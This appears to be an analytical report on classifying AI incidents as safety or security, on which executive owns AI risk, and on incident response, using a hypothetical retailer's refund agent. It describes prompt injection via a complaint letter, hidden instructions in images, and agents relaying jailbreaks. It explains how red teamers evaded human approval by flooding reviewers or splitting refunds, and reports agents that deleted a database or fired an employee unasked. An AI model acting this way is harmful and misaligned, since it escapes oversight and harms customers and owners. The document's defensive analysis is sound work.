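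The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use, which it defined as employing AI to cause harm intentionally. Lin and colleagues suggest that worry about unlikely but irreversible catastrophes helped give the word such a broad meaning in international discussions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, rather than into safety and security. Systemic risks result from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs.

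### Where five events belong

The table shows how each document classifies five events. A blank cell means the document has no category that names the event or anything close to it.

| Event | Cisco | Microsoft, 2025 | EU code | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Security | Security | | |
| Jailbreak | Security for the attack, safety for any harmful content | Security | Safety | Weakness in safeguards |
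| Confident false answer | Safety | Safety | Tendency of the model | Malfunction |
| Biased decision | | Safety | Tendency of the model | |
| Agent deleting data | | Safety, but a similar case is under security | | Malfunction |

Nearly every test classifies a prompt injection that steals data as a security problem and a confident false answer as a safety problem, and the documents agree on both cases. The tests give conflicting results for attacks that harm outsiders, as a jailbreak may, and for accidents that harm the owner, such as an unprompted deletion, and the documents disagree about them too.

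The agreement on prompt injection is narrow, because it rests on two documents, both by security specialists at large vendors. Chang and colleagues list 19 goals that an attacker might have, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 variants of those techniques. The complaint letter with a hidden line about refunds would come under the goal of hijacking the agent's purpose and the technique of indirect prompt injection. Bryan and colleagues consider this kind of injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because agents read so much outside material and one injection can lead to other failures.

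None of the four documents clearly treats false answers as a security matter, but Cisco's terms could easily confuse a reader. Its safety taxonomy lists hallucinations under "Integrity Compromise", and its definition of security also includes protection from "integrity compromise". In the taxonomy, the phrase refers to content that misleads people or undermines trust, while in the definition it refers to the condition of the system.

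Cisco's numbering adds to the confusion. Chang and colleagues explain that harmful content doesn't have to result from an attack, but in the appendix they list all 25 kinds of harmful content as variants under one of the 19 attacker goals. One of these is "Unauthorized Medical Advice", so the agent's mistake about the herbal remedy would have a code meant for an adversary's methods. A company that counts its incidents by these codes could report attacks that never happened.

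### Why they disagree about jailbreaks

The documents differ on jailbreaks partly because they classify different things. Chang and colleagues classify the attack as a security matter and any resulting hate speech or malware as a separate safety violation. They recommend testing the two together. They list five kinds of jailbreak and 25 kinds of harmful content, so a complete set of tests would cover 125 combinations.

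The EU code classifies the defence, treating a trained refusal as a safety mitigation that developers must make robust enough to withstand jailbreaking. Both classifications are compatible, but they affect where a buyer should look for evidence. Under the code, developers describe their safeguards against jailbreaks with their other safety mitigations. The retailer wouldn't find them in the account of security, which covers matters such as encrypting the model's weights and which attackers the developer expects to keep out.

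The attackers that the code requires developers to plan for include a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on a single operation. The swindler who wanted help with his letters doesn't need such resources, because he isn't trying to steal the model.

Bryan and colleagues include jailbreaks only where agents add something new to the problem. They list separately the jailbreaks that emerge when several agents work together. An attacker who understands the system's structure writes a prompt that leads one agent to produce the jailbreak text and pass it to the next. A filter that checks users' messages for known jailbreaks may miss this text because it comes from an agent.

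In another of their scenarios, a user's jailbreak changes an agent's instructions so that it rejects every later request, including those from other customers. This loss of availability is a much clearer security failure than a customer getting the refund agent to write a rude poem. Both are called jailbreaks, so a company may need to classify jailbreaks by their effect on the system as well as by the rule they break.

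### Biased decisions and deleted data

Of the four documents, only Microsoft's (Bryan et al.) clearly classifies biased decisions, which it puts under safety. Its example is an agent that manages calendars for colleagues around the world. With no instructions about whom to favour, the agent gives priority to people in the United States, so everyone else gets worse working hours. NVIDIA's framework also puts bias under safety.

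Chang and colleagues include fairness in their definition of safety, but their 25 safety categories describe harmful content. The refund agent could refuse customers in some neighbourhoods more often than in others while sending polite messages, and none of the 25 categories would fit. Cisco compares its own framework with others and gives it full marks in all seven areas, but biased decisions are not one of those areas, so the comparison doesn't show the gap.

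The EU code lists discriminatory bias, hallucination and unreliable performance among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. Developers have to consider these tendencies when they look for systemic risks, but the list doesn't label any of them as safety or security. The 2025 International AI Safety Report also covered bias. The 2026 edition leaves it out, along with privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems.

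Microsoft's taxonomy classifies one scenario in a way that contradicts its own definitions. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that has to make sure new entries go into a database. When storage starts to run out, the agent deletes all the existing entries to make room. They classify this as a safety failure, in which an agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. By Microsoft's definition it should be a security failure, because the agent deleted data that the database was supposed to keep available.

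Bryan and colleagues count a similar scenario as a security failure, which they call "excessive agency". A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes it without asking. Nobody attacked the system, and the employee suffers most.

The scenarios seem to have been grouped by cause rather than by loss of integrity, since the unauthorized changes to personnel records and the deletion of the database both involved such a loss. The agent that deleted the database pursued its goal too single-mindedly, while the agent that changed the records had more access and freedom than its job required. Grouping by cause is a sensible way to choose a remedy, but narrower permissions would have prevented both events. The retailer's unprompted deletion of customer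 records could plausibly go under either heading, or under "misinterpretation of instructions", another of Microsoft's safety entries.

Cisco has no category for the deletion. Chang and colleagues list sabotage and weak access controls, but these entries describe what an attacker does or exploits. Their emphasis on accountability suggests they would want someone to answer for the deletion. An analyst using these lists would still have to invent an attacker or leave the incident out.

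The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is easier to apply, because its category of malfunctions doesn't depend on whether there was an attacker or who was harmed. The report warns that agents' failures are riskier than a chatbot's because people have less chance to intervene before harm occurs. A law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside intended parameters. The deletion fits that description well. But the category doesn't correspond to a department, so a company can't use it to assign the work.

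The EU code bases its deadlines for reporting serious incidents on the harm caused, so no one has to decide whether an incident is a matter of safety or security. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. An agent that wiped a power grid's control data could therefore trigger the two-day deadline, whether or not an attacker was involved. These deadlines apply to developers, not the retailer, but a company could use the same method for its own incidents.

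### What a year of red teaming added

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) makes the taxonomy more of a security document by adding seven failure modes, nearly all of which require an attacker. In one, an agent that works through a computer screen follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an image or in text too small for people to read. In another, a compromised agent claims a false identity or more authority than it has, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check the claim.

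The exception is an agent that reveals how it works, such as which tools it can use or what makes it ask for human approval. It may do this simply because someone asked. Microsoft considers such a leak mostly a reputational problem for an ordinary chatbot but a serious one for an agent, because an attacker can use the details to plan the next step. Giving a chatbot tools can therefore turn the same disclosure into a security problem.

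The revision draws on 12 months of tests against deployed agents, which is better evidence than the interviews and forecasts behind much of the first version. But because red teams set out to find attacks, a year of their work was likely to uncover new ones, and it provides little evidence of how often agents cause damage when no one is attacking them. Microsoft doesn't specify in its announcement whether the new entries belong to safety or security.

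In the tests, red teamers also bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. Sometimes they sent so many requests that reviewers stopped reading them carefully. At other times they split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. If the retailer requires approval only for refunds above 50 dollars, an attacker who wants 2,000 dollars could ask for 40 refunds of exactly 50. Microsoft found that detecting this gradual escalation requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most systems did not do. It recommends splitting a compound action into its parts before a reviewer sees it, and basing each approval request's summary on the agent's actual tool calls, because the agent's own description may be misleading.

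### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security".

The British government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said that the institute's work would not change, so supporters could present the new name as a clearer description of its existing work. But by explicitly excluding bias, the government narrowed what outsiders could expect from the institute.

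The American change was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a break with censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security. CAISI remained part of NIST and continued to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. The government also asked CAISI to assess AI systems from rival countries and to oppose foreign rules that the government considered burdensome for American companies.

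Critics worried about what a narrower definition would leave out. Axios, reporting after the British announcement but before the American one, noted that treating safety mainly as security could exclude ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would see AI safety as a censorship issue, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He warned against dismissing a problem as merely a bias or content issue. But he doubted that the new names would change regulation much, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

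Dane Sherrets of HackerOne told Axios that some of Britain's safety work appeared to be continuing, including efforts to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material. Both men work for companies that sell security services, and they gave these early impressions within weeks of the British change.

Much of the subject matter of AI safety has survived under other names at the AI Security Institute and CAISI, so later events support Sherrets more than the fear that safety work would disappear. The AI Security Institute provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on loss of control. In its January 2026 request about agents, CAISI counted some misaligned behaviour as a security risk even when nobody had attacked the model.

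Bias is the clearest omission, and the name of an organisation or document is a poor guide to whether it covers bias. The British institute excluded bias and changed its name to "Security". The International AI Safety Report also dropped bias but kept "Safety" in its title. Neither offers a retailer much help in checking whether its agent treats customers fairly. The retailer would do better to compare the agent's refund decisions across neighbourhoods.

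## Who is accountable for AI risk inside companies?

Someone at the retailer has to order that comparison and answer for the results. Which executive does this depends largely on the company's size, and about one in six companies has no single executive accountable for AI governance.

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey by IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, and Artico Search, which recruits them. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff took part in 2025 and 2026. Only CISOs answered the questions about AI, which were new this year. The table shows how many named the CISO or the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's IT, as the executive primarily accountable for AI governance.

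| Company's annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI is most often accountable for AI risk (22%). In each company size band, 15% to 19% of CISOs said no single executive is accountable.

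Only 73 CISOs answered for the largest companies, so those figures are rough. About 16 of them named the chief AI officer (22%) and about 13 named the CIO (18%). If two of the 16 had named the CIO instead, the CIO would have come first. The finding that the CISO's share is smaller at large companies is more dependable. About 65 of the 249 CISOs at the smallest companies said they held the job themselves, compared with about five of the 73 at the largest, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The difference between 11% and 7% could be chance.

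The survey may also overstate the CISO's role at small companies in general, because every company in it has a CISO, while a retailer with 80 employees may not have one.

A company with no single executive accountable for AI risk may still have a committee that oversees it. BSI, the British standards body, lists governance councils among the arrangements companies use, along with chief AI officers and wider remits for CIOs, and suggests that no best approach has emerged. But a committee would be slow to decide whether to turn off an AI refund agent that starts deleting records at night.

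### Heads of AI security

Hinton reports that 65% of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue have a head of AI security. This is a dedicated role at 18% of companies that size, while 47% combine it with another leadership job. Nick Kakolowski, research director at IANS, says respondents mentioned it more often than any other new role.

Press reports seem to conflict about smaller companies. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports the position at 9% of companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue and 6% of those with less. Hinton also gives 6% for the smallest companies, but only for dedicated roles, and says another 38% combine the role with another job. Coker's figures for smaller companies therefore probably leave out combined roles, while his 65% for the largest includes them. Counting both kinds of role, 65% of the largest companies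 and 44% of the smallest have the position, a much smaller gap than the more than tenfold difference in Coker's figures.

Appointing a head of AI security doesn't settle who is accountable for AI governance. A retailer could hire someone to protect its AI refund agent from attackers and still have nobody to decide whether the agent treats customers fairly.

### Why vendors' surveys give different answers

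Vendors report very different levels of CISO responsibility for AI. HackerOne's *The 15% Advantage* (2025) reports that 84% of CISOs are responsible for AI security, and Splunk's *The CISO Report* reports that 96% oversee AI governance and risk. Acuvity (2025), an AI security company now part of Proofpoint, found that only 14.5% of its respondents said the CISO or the security organisation had primary responsibility for AI security.

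| Survey | Respondents | Subject | What the figure measures | CISO's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico, from Hinton | 514 CISOs | AI governance | Primary accountability | 7% to 26% |
| Acuvity | 275 executives in several departments | AI security | Primary responsibility | 14.5% |
| HackerOne | 400 CISOs | AI security, sometimes with safety | Responsibility | 84% |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs | AI governance and risk | Oversight | 96% |

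The wording of the question probably explains most of the gap. Suppose the retailer's CIO is accountable for AI governance, while its CISO approves the agent's access to customer data and sits on the committee that reviews new uses of AI. The CISO can truthfully tell a researcher that she oversees AI governance, but if asked which executive has primary accountability, she will name the CIO.

IANS and Splunk both surveyed CISOs about nearly the same subject, yet their figures differ by at least 70 percentage points, so CISOs exaggerating their own importance can't explain the gap.

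Acuvity surveyed a wider group that included CIOs, chief data officers, and directors in risk and compliance, so people outside security could name their own departments. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) gives the full results. Respondents most often named the CIO or IT organisation (29%), followed by the chief data officer (17.4%) and infrastructure teams (15%). The CISO came fourth, ahead of the chief technology officer or engineering (12.3%), and 10.1% of respondents said responsibility was shared.

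Even so, Acuvity's results are close to those of IANS and Artico. When the answers from all 514 CISOs are pooled, about 26% named the CIO and about 18% named the CISO. Some of the similarity may be chance, since one survey covered governance and the other security, and their mixes of large and small companies may have differed. But both groups named the CIO more often than the CISO when they had to choose one executive.

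The sponsors' interests show most clearly in how they present the results. HackerOne, whose customers are CISOs, applies the 84% figure to "AI security" on one page of its report and to "AI security and safety" on another, while a press release, HackerOne (2025), applies it to "AI safety" alone. Acuvity sold AI governance tools, and its report says 39% of companies lack any form of AI governance. Only 3% of respondents chose "none"; the 39% also includes companies with ad hoc practices or defined frameworks.

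Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, similarly complains in IT Brief Australia that most data on AI risk comes from vendors and reflects the supply side. He is right to be wary, but Artico is a recruiter and itself benefits when companies create security posts.

### Who answers for safety

These surveys provide little evidence about who owns AI safety. IANS and Artico asked about AI governance, which may include safety, but a CISO could have answered with only access controls in mind. Acuvity asked about security. HackerOne comes closest, but its report doesn't include the question, so the 84% could mean that CISOs answer for harmful advice or only that they protect the models. HackerOne's Sprague cites the survey to argue that CISOs already own both safety and security, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

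In the same survey, only about one in three CISOs included AI systems in offensive testing (looking for weaknesses as an attacker would), and 52% intended to start within a year. Some of the CISOs who said they were responsible for AI must therefore have been leaving it out of these tests.

There is better evidence that some safety problems reach security teams. HackerOne (2026) found that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities on its platform rose by 222% in two years, while those about misinformation rose by 455%. Without the starting numbers, these percentages don't show how common the reports are. Under most of the tests for sorting risks, a false answer is a safety failure, yet outside researchers report such answers through programmes that companies set up for security flaws. But a security team that receives a report about false medical advice may pass it to someone else, who is then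 accountable for the harm.

Few companies have a board committee dedicated to AI ethics or responsible AI. Hinton reports that 21% of the largest companies in the IANS and Artico survey, and 9% of smaller ones, had fully implemented one. Between 43% and 48% had no plans for one.

### How companies divide the work

Practitioners usually describe a division much like Knostic's, in which security teams handle attacks, legal and privacy teams handle harm and liability, and product teams handle the system's behaviour. The evidence for this division comes from their accounts, since the ownership surveys record which executive is in charge and include little about what each department does.

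According to CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem*, security teams can detect problems but can't enforce a solution, legal teams write policies without seeing how people use the tools, and product teams release features faster than governance can keep up. Stephen Vintz of the security company Tenable describes a longer chain in ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious about tackling the AI "responsibility gap"*. He says data scientists, machine-learning engineers, product managers and lawyers all play a part before security does. At the retailer, the security team would first see the refund agent after other people had chosen the model and connected it to the customer database.

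Reco, another vendor, proposes that whoever owns a risk in its ordinary form should also own it when AI is involved. The CISO would answer for stolen order histories, the general counsel for legal claims over what the agent writes, and the CFO for money it spends without approval. The retailer wouldn't need any new executives. The rule is less clear when a hidden line in a complaint letter makes the agent overpay, because the CFO is responsible for the loss but the CISO was supposed to prevent the attack.

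As a partial remedy, the consultancy Crowe's *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* recommends naming an accountable person for each category of risk, such as fairness, privacy or security, and making someone responsible for each handoff between teams. In the complaint letter example, the security team might find out how the instruction got through and then pass the case to finance, which would try to recover the money. The retailer would still need to decide in advance who could turn the agent off in the meantime.

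Cherry Bekaert, an advisory firm, divides AI risk among the chief AI officer, the CISO and the chief compliance officer. It warns that a board may lose confidence if it has to gather four executives to find out which AI systems the company uses and what risks they carry. To make the arrangement work, Cherry Bekaert wants the chief AI officer to have clear authority to say no, even if that slows adoption. Saying no may be difficult for an executive whom the company judges by how much AI it adopts.

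### Blame without authority

CISOs and their advisers complain that companies blame them for failures they had no power to prevent. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) gives the experts' usual answer that CISOs' authority must match their accountability. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), which draws on a survey of 113 CISOs, attributes the problem to the speed of adoption. Companies deployed generative AI while security teams were still writing the rules for it, and those teams became responsible for decisions they hadn't made.

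In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, Marshall Erwin (2026), the CISO of the cloud company Fastly, supports the complaint with his company's own survey. It found that the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach at 73% of organisations. But IT operations helps manage incidents at 69% of them and the cybersecurity team at 64%, and engineers outside the security team may be the ones who stop an attack. Respondents were evenly split on whether ownership was clear, with 43% on each side.

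A CISO can be accountable for work that other teams do, so these figures don't prove that CISOs lack authority. She has a fair complaint if she can't get those teams to act. Erwin's stronger point is that other departments often also control the budgets, systems and decisions needed to prevent a breach.

Suppose the retailer's CISO asks that the payment system enforce the refund limit. The head of product refuses because the change would delay the launch by a month, and a customer later talks the agent into paying him $2,000. According to Reco, a risk owner needs visibility, authority, a budget and consequences for failure. This CISO could see the problem and will suffer the consequences, but she had neither the authority to stop the launch nor the budget to pay for the change.

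Erwin suggests that boards ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a risk and, if it delayed the fix, who accepted the risk. In this case, the head of product did. If the retailer had made him sign a statement accepting the risk before launch, the board would know whom to ask about the $2,000, and he might have thought harder about the delay.

Fastly also found that half of the companies it calls AI-first lack clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of others. The AI-first companies took 6.8 months to recover from incidents, and the others took 3.9 months. Better governance might shorten recovery, but the AI-first companies may have taken longer because their incidents were harder to deal with. In that group, 44% said that attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, compared with 6% of the rest.

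The closest figure on blame comes from HackerOne's 2026 survey of 111 security leaders at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. When AI gets a security decision wrong, such as dismissing a real intrusion as a false alarm, 39% said the CISO takes the blame, and only 10% had a formal framework for who owns the decision. The CISO may well have chosen the AI tool, which would make the blame fairer than it would be for the mistakes of a refund agent that another department bought.

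CIOs and chief technology officers (CTOs) share this complaint with CISOs. People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems* describes an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries, in which 67% of CIOs and CTOs said they answer for AI systems they don't fully control. Moving accountability from the CISO to the CIO may therefore only give the same problem to someone else. BSI likewise concludes that the accountable person's job title matters less than whether they have the power and resources to act across departments.

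IT Brief New Zealand reports that an IANS survey from April and May 2026 linked clear accountability to greater confidence among CISOs. That is a reason to decide early who is accountable for AI risk, but greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean a company is safer.

### A wider role for the CISO

Others think CISOs should take on more of the job. *The new AI risk problem no one leader fully owns*, by Rich Cooper of the risk software vendor Fusion Risk Management, quotes a prediction by the research firm Forrester that CISOs "will be the trust and assurance authority for the business". Much of Cooper's argument concerns what happens when an AI system fails and someone has to know which services depend on it, trace the decisions it made and judge whether employees can go back to working without it. Security teams are a natural choice because they already handle technology risk across a company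 and respond to incidents.

This is a good argument for putting the CISO in charge when the refund agent fails suddenly, but a weaker one when harm builds up slowly. If the agent refuses refunds more often in some neighbourhoods, nothing stops working, and the security team may have no incident to respond to. Someone has to decide what counts as fair treatment, and experience with intrusions is of limited help.

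In The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders*, Acuvity's chief executive, Satyam Sinha, says that CIOs lead while companies are still choosing tools and setting policies, because CIOs oversee the adoption of new technology. He expects the security work to move to CISOs as companies come to understand the risks.

The IANS and Artico figures neither confirm nor refute this. The largest companies, which one might expect to be the furthest along, are the least likely to have a CISO responsible for AI governance, but they are also the most likely to have a head of AI security. Sinha predicted a shift in security work, which a company could move to its security department while leaving AI governance with someone else.

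In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, Alspach (2026) reports that Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, wants one person to have formal responsibility for AI risk and the full support of the board. Whelan cares less about which executive a company chooses, so it could be the CISO or someone else. He admits that the job would be unpopular, because it involves telling colleagues to slow down, and he advises whoever holds it to work with the general counsel and the chief risk officer.

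Deloitte's position is between these two, with the CISO coordinating the company's AI risks but not owning them all. At the retailer, the CISO could keep the list of risks, make sure each has a named owner and lead the response when the agent fails. The head of product would still be accountable for the agent's advice about bleach, and would need the authority to take the agent offline.

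## Should one team handle safety and security together?

A company will usually do best with separate safety and security specialists who share one process for handling incidents. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of arguments, a few historical cases and official guidance, and includes no comparison of how differently organised companies handled incidents.

### Three structures

In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security inside one AI risk-management function. They work at Red Hat, a software company that sells a packaged AI system. At the retailer, a security team would handle stolen passwords and hidden instructions, while a safety team would handle dangerous advice and unfair refusals. Each team would have its own staff and procedures, and the two would share information when a problem affected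 both.

A company could instead create one integrated function, with a single head, budget and list of incidents. Sprague proposes a version of this, in which the CISO does both jobs. Although Lin and colleagues define safety and security by different causes, they also want the two fields to converge in a unified approach to risk. But they ask for cross-functional teams and integrated incident response, which wouldn't require a company to merge any departments.

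Deloitte's arrangement keeps separate teams under one coordinating executive. It is fairly similar to the parallel teams described by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who also put both teams under one risk function and warn that managing them separately leads to missed risks and poor coordination. The practical difference is whether the person at the top can give both teams orders during an incident or only receives their reports afterwards.

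### How AI developers sort reports

AI developers' rules for outside researchers show how they sort incoming reports, but not how they organize their departments. The differences matter most when a report is hard to classify.

Suppose a researcher finds that a developer's agent sometimes emails files to strangers, but he can't tell why. Microsoft would take the report through the same portal as any other. At OpenAI he could guess which bounty to use, and a wrong guess would matter little because the safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. A wrong guess might cause a longer delay at Anthropic, which uses separate addresses and sets an acknowledgment deadline only for vulnerability reports.

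Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty and suggest that safety and security reporting forms may need to share some fields. Both teams need to know how the researcher found the problem, how to reproduce it and what harm it could do. So even a company with separate teams has a good reason to collect reports in one place.

### The case for separate teams

Safety and security work require different skills. Security specialists know about encryption, network defence, access control and the ways attackers manipulate models. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that safety problems also involve philosophy and cognitive science, and that the people with relevant experience often work in trust and privacy teams at social media companies. A tester who can break into the retailer's payment system may not know how to judge whether the retailer's refund decisions are fair.

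This premise is true, but it gives little support for separate teams. Legal departments employ tax lawyers and employment lawyers under one general counsel. The retailer needs both safety and security specialists, but they could report to the same boss.

The two fields also use different measures. Security teams care more about the worst result an attacker can cause than about the average, which affects how much proof they need. Qi and colleagues note that a single successful attack can be enough to discredit a defence. By contrast, one refused refund in a poor neighbourhood is very weak evidence of bias. A safety team would have to compare hundreds of decisions and check that whoever collected them hadn't picked only the refusals.

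Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a separate numbering system for safety hazards, modelled on the public catalogue of security flaws, and a neutral panel to settle disputes over the evidence in a report. A manager who demanded a working exploit before acting on any report would ignore most complaints about bias.

They also argue that vulnerabilities and hazards develop differently over time. A vulnerability exists from the moment someone writes the faulty code, whereas an acceptable answer can become unacceptable as social expectations change. This contrast is too simple for AI agents, because the refund agent could become easier to hijack overnight if its vendor updated the model or an engineer gave it a new tool.

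The last premise is that one aim tends to crowd out the other. Qi and colleagues' best example is American medical device makers, who needed explicit cybersecurity rules even though they already worked under a safety regime. Their other example is the word count from Meta's Llama report, in which "security" hardly appeared.

The medical device case is good evidence that people working under a safety regime can overlook attackers for years. But the remedy was an explicit security requirement for the same manufacturers, and a company could add a similar requirement without creating a separate department. The word count is much weaker evidence, because it measures only what Meta chose to publish, and a busy security team can publish very little.

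Security can also crowd out safety, when a security team rejects a protection because attackers can beat it. For example, the retailer could make its agent check that the name on an email matches the name on the order. A security team might dismiss this check because an attacker could hide an instruction to skip it, but the check would still catch many honest mix-ups.

### The case for integration

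Accidents and attacks often have a common cause. If the refund agent treats every sentence in a complaint letter as an instruction, a confused customer can mislead it by accident and a criminal can do so on purpose. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of excessive trust as a safety flaw that attackers can exploit.

They also describe a cycle in which fixing one problem creates another. Suppose the safety team gets the agent to explain its refusals in more detail, so customers can challenge unfair decisions. Fraudsters can then read the explanations to learn which stories work. If the security team hears about the change only after launch, it will have to undo some of the safety team's work.

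Both teams also need the same records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's guide, recommends logging what people ask a model, how it answers, which documents it retrieves and which tools it uses. Investigators can search the answers for bias and false statements as well as for leaked passwords and personal data. If the retailer kept two sets of logs, it would have to pay for both and protect two copies of its customers' messages.

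Another argument for a single team is that separate teams can miss problems that neither sees as its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that trust and safety teams have often worked apart from security, so a company's overall risk programme may leave their work out. Rules for passing incidents to senior managers can also fail. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested an eight-criterion framework on ten incidents and identified design patterns that cause people to miss incidents the rules are meant to catch. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a handoff between two departments adds another point at which an incident can be missed.

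These are good arguments for sharing logs, report forms and incident procedures, but weaker ones for merging the specialists, since a merged team could still neglect whichever subject its head knows less about. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, similarly advises large companies in *Thought for the week* to add AI procedures to their existing incident plans and use the same leadership team, because a standalone process could cause confusion.

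Japan's AI Safety Institute also favours building on existing procedures. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) covers both wrong decisions by an AI system and downtime from cyberattacks. The longer edition adds a confirmation procedure for the chief AI officer, so that extending the security team's process doesn't leave that executive out.

A small company may have to give both jobs to one person. It can reduce the risk that one job crowds out the other by keeping separate lists of safety and security tests and requiring that person to complete both before a release.

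### Choosing who responds first

A company can't decide which team responds first based on whether someone intended the harm, because finding that out is part of the response. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026), who works at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed. The plan should describe what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause.

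American guidance still depends heavily on the cause of an incident. Raunak and Cihon proposed separate recommendations for attacks on AI systems and for misuse and malfunctions. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's existing guidelines are for cybersecurity incidents. The definition of a control incident from NIST, NSA and CISA also depends on the cause. These distinctions help people choose repairs and keep statistics, but a company that has just discovered a leak may not know which guidance applies.

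Responsibilities are also unsettled. In November 2026, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST included clarifying the duties of model developers, deployers and users in its list of future work.

Companies could more practically decide which team responds first by looking at the effects already visible. If data has gone to the wrong place, or an agent has changed another system without permission, security should respond first. If the agent has given dangerous advice or treated some customers unfairly, the product and safety teams should respond first, while security checks for tampering. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) proposes a similar rule for misuse, treating it as a security incident if a hosted model wasn't supposed to fulfil the request.

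One objection is that most AI incidents don't involve an attacker. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021 had no attacker. The sample predates today's agents, and companies may have kept many attacks out of the news. Still, the figure suggests that sending every AI incident to security would waste a lot of time.

But checking for attacks can be worthwhile even when they are rare. Suppose the retailer has 100 leaks and five are attacks. If an initial security check costs $1,000, checking all 100 costs $100,000. If each attack that the retailer mistakes for an accident causes another $100,000 of damage, skipping the checks costs $500,000. With these invented figures, and assuming the checks catch every attack, checking saves money if more than one leak in 100 is an attack. The checks would not be worth the money for rude poems, where a delay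 does little damage.

### Handling one misdirected email

On Monday morning, a customer tells the retailer that its refund agent emailed her a file containing 300 other customers' names, addresses and order histories. The agent had been reading complaint letters overnight. One letter may have contained hidden instructions, or the agent may have confused two customers with similar names.

| Step | Lead | Support |
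|---|---|---|
| Containment | Security team | Product team |
| Evidence | Security team | AI engineers |
| Notification | Legal and privacy team | Security and communications teams |
| Diagnosis | AI engineers | Safety and security teams |
| Repair | Product team | Safety and security teams |
| Review | Coordinating executive | Everyone involved |

This division loosely follows a sample plan from the Coalition for Secure AI, in which an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline, AI engineers for the technical investigation, and lawyers for external communications. These assignments don't depend on whether the incident is a matter of safety or security. At the retailer, the head of security could act as commander until the coordinating executive takes over the review.

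The security team's first job is to stop the agent from sending more email. The team can disable the email tool and revoke the agent's access to customer records, while the product team moves refund requests to human staff. Someone should also ask the customer to delete the file and confirm that she hasn't forwarded it. Her report makes it less likely that she is a thief, but an attacker may have sent copies elsewhere, so the security team also has to search the agent's other messages.

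Containment can destroy evidence. Clearing the agent's memory might remove a malicious instruction, but it would also remove the best clue to its source. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. In a leak like this one, the security team should cut off email immediately, then copy the memory before clearing or restarting anything.

The team also needs the complaint letters, the agent's standing instructions, its exact outputs, the model version and a record of each tool the agent used. Engineers can't recreate all of this later, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Brennen recommends instructions for chain of custody, meaning a record of who handled the evidence and when. The AI engineers can help find the material, but they should work on copies so nobody accidentally changes the originals.

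The legal and privacy team can't wait until the cause is known. If the file includes European customers, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority may expire at nine o'clock on Thursday. The retailer can report what it knows and add details later. The lawyers have to judge the risk to the 300 customers, and if it is high, the retailer must also tell those customers. To judge the risk, the lawyers need to know what was in the file and who received it, which the security team can usually establish sooner than the cause.

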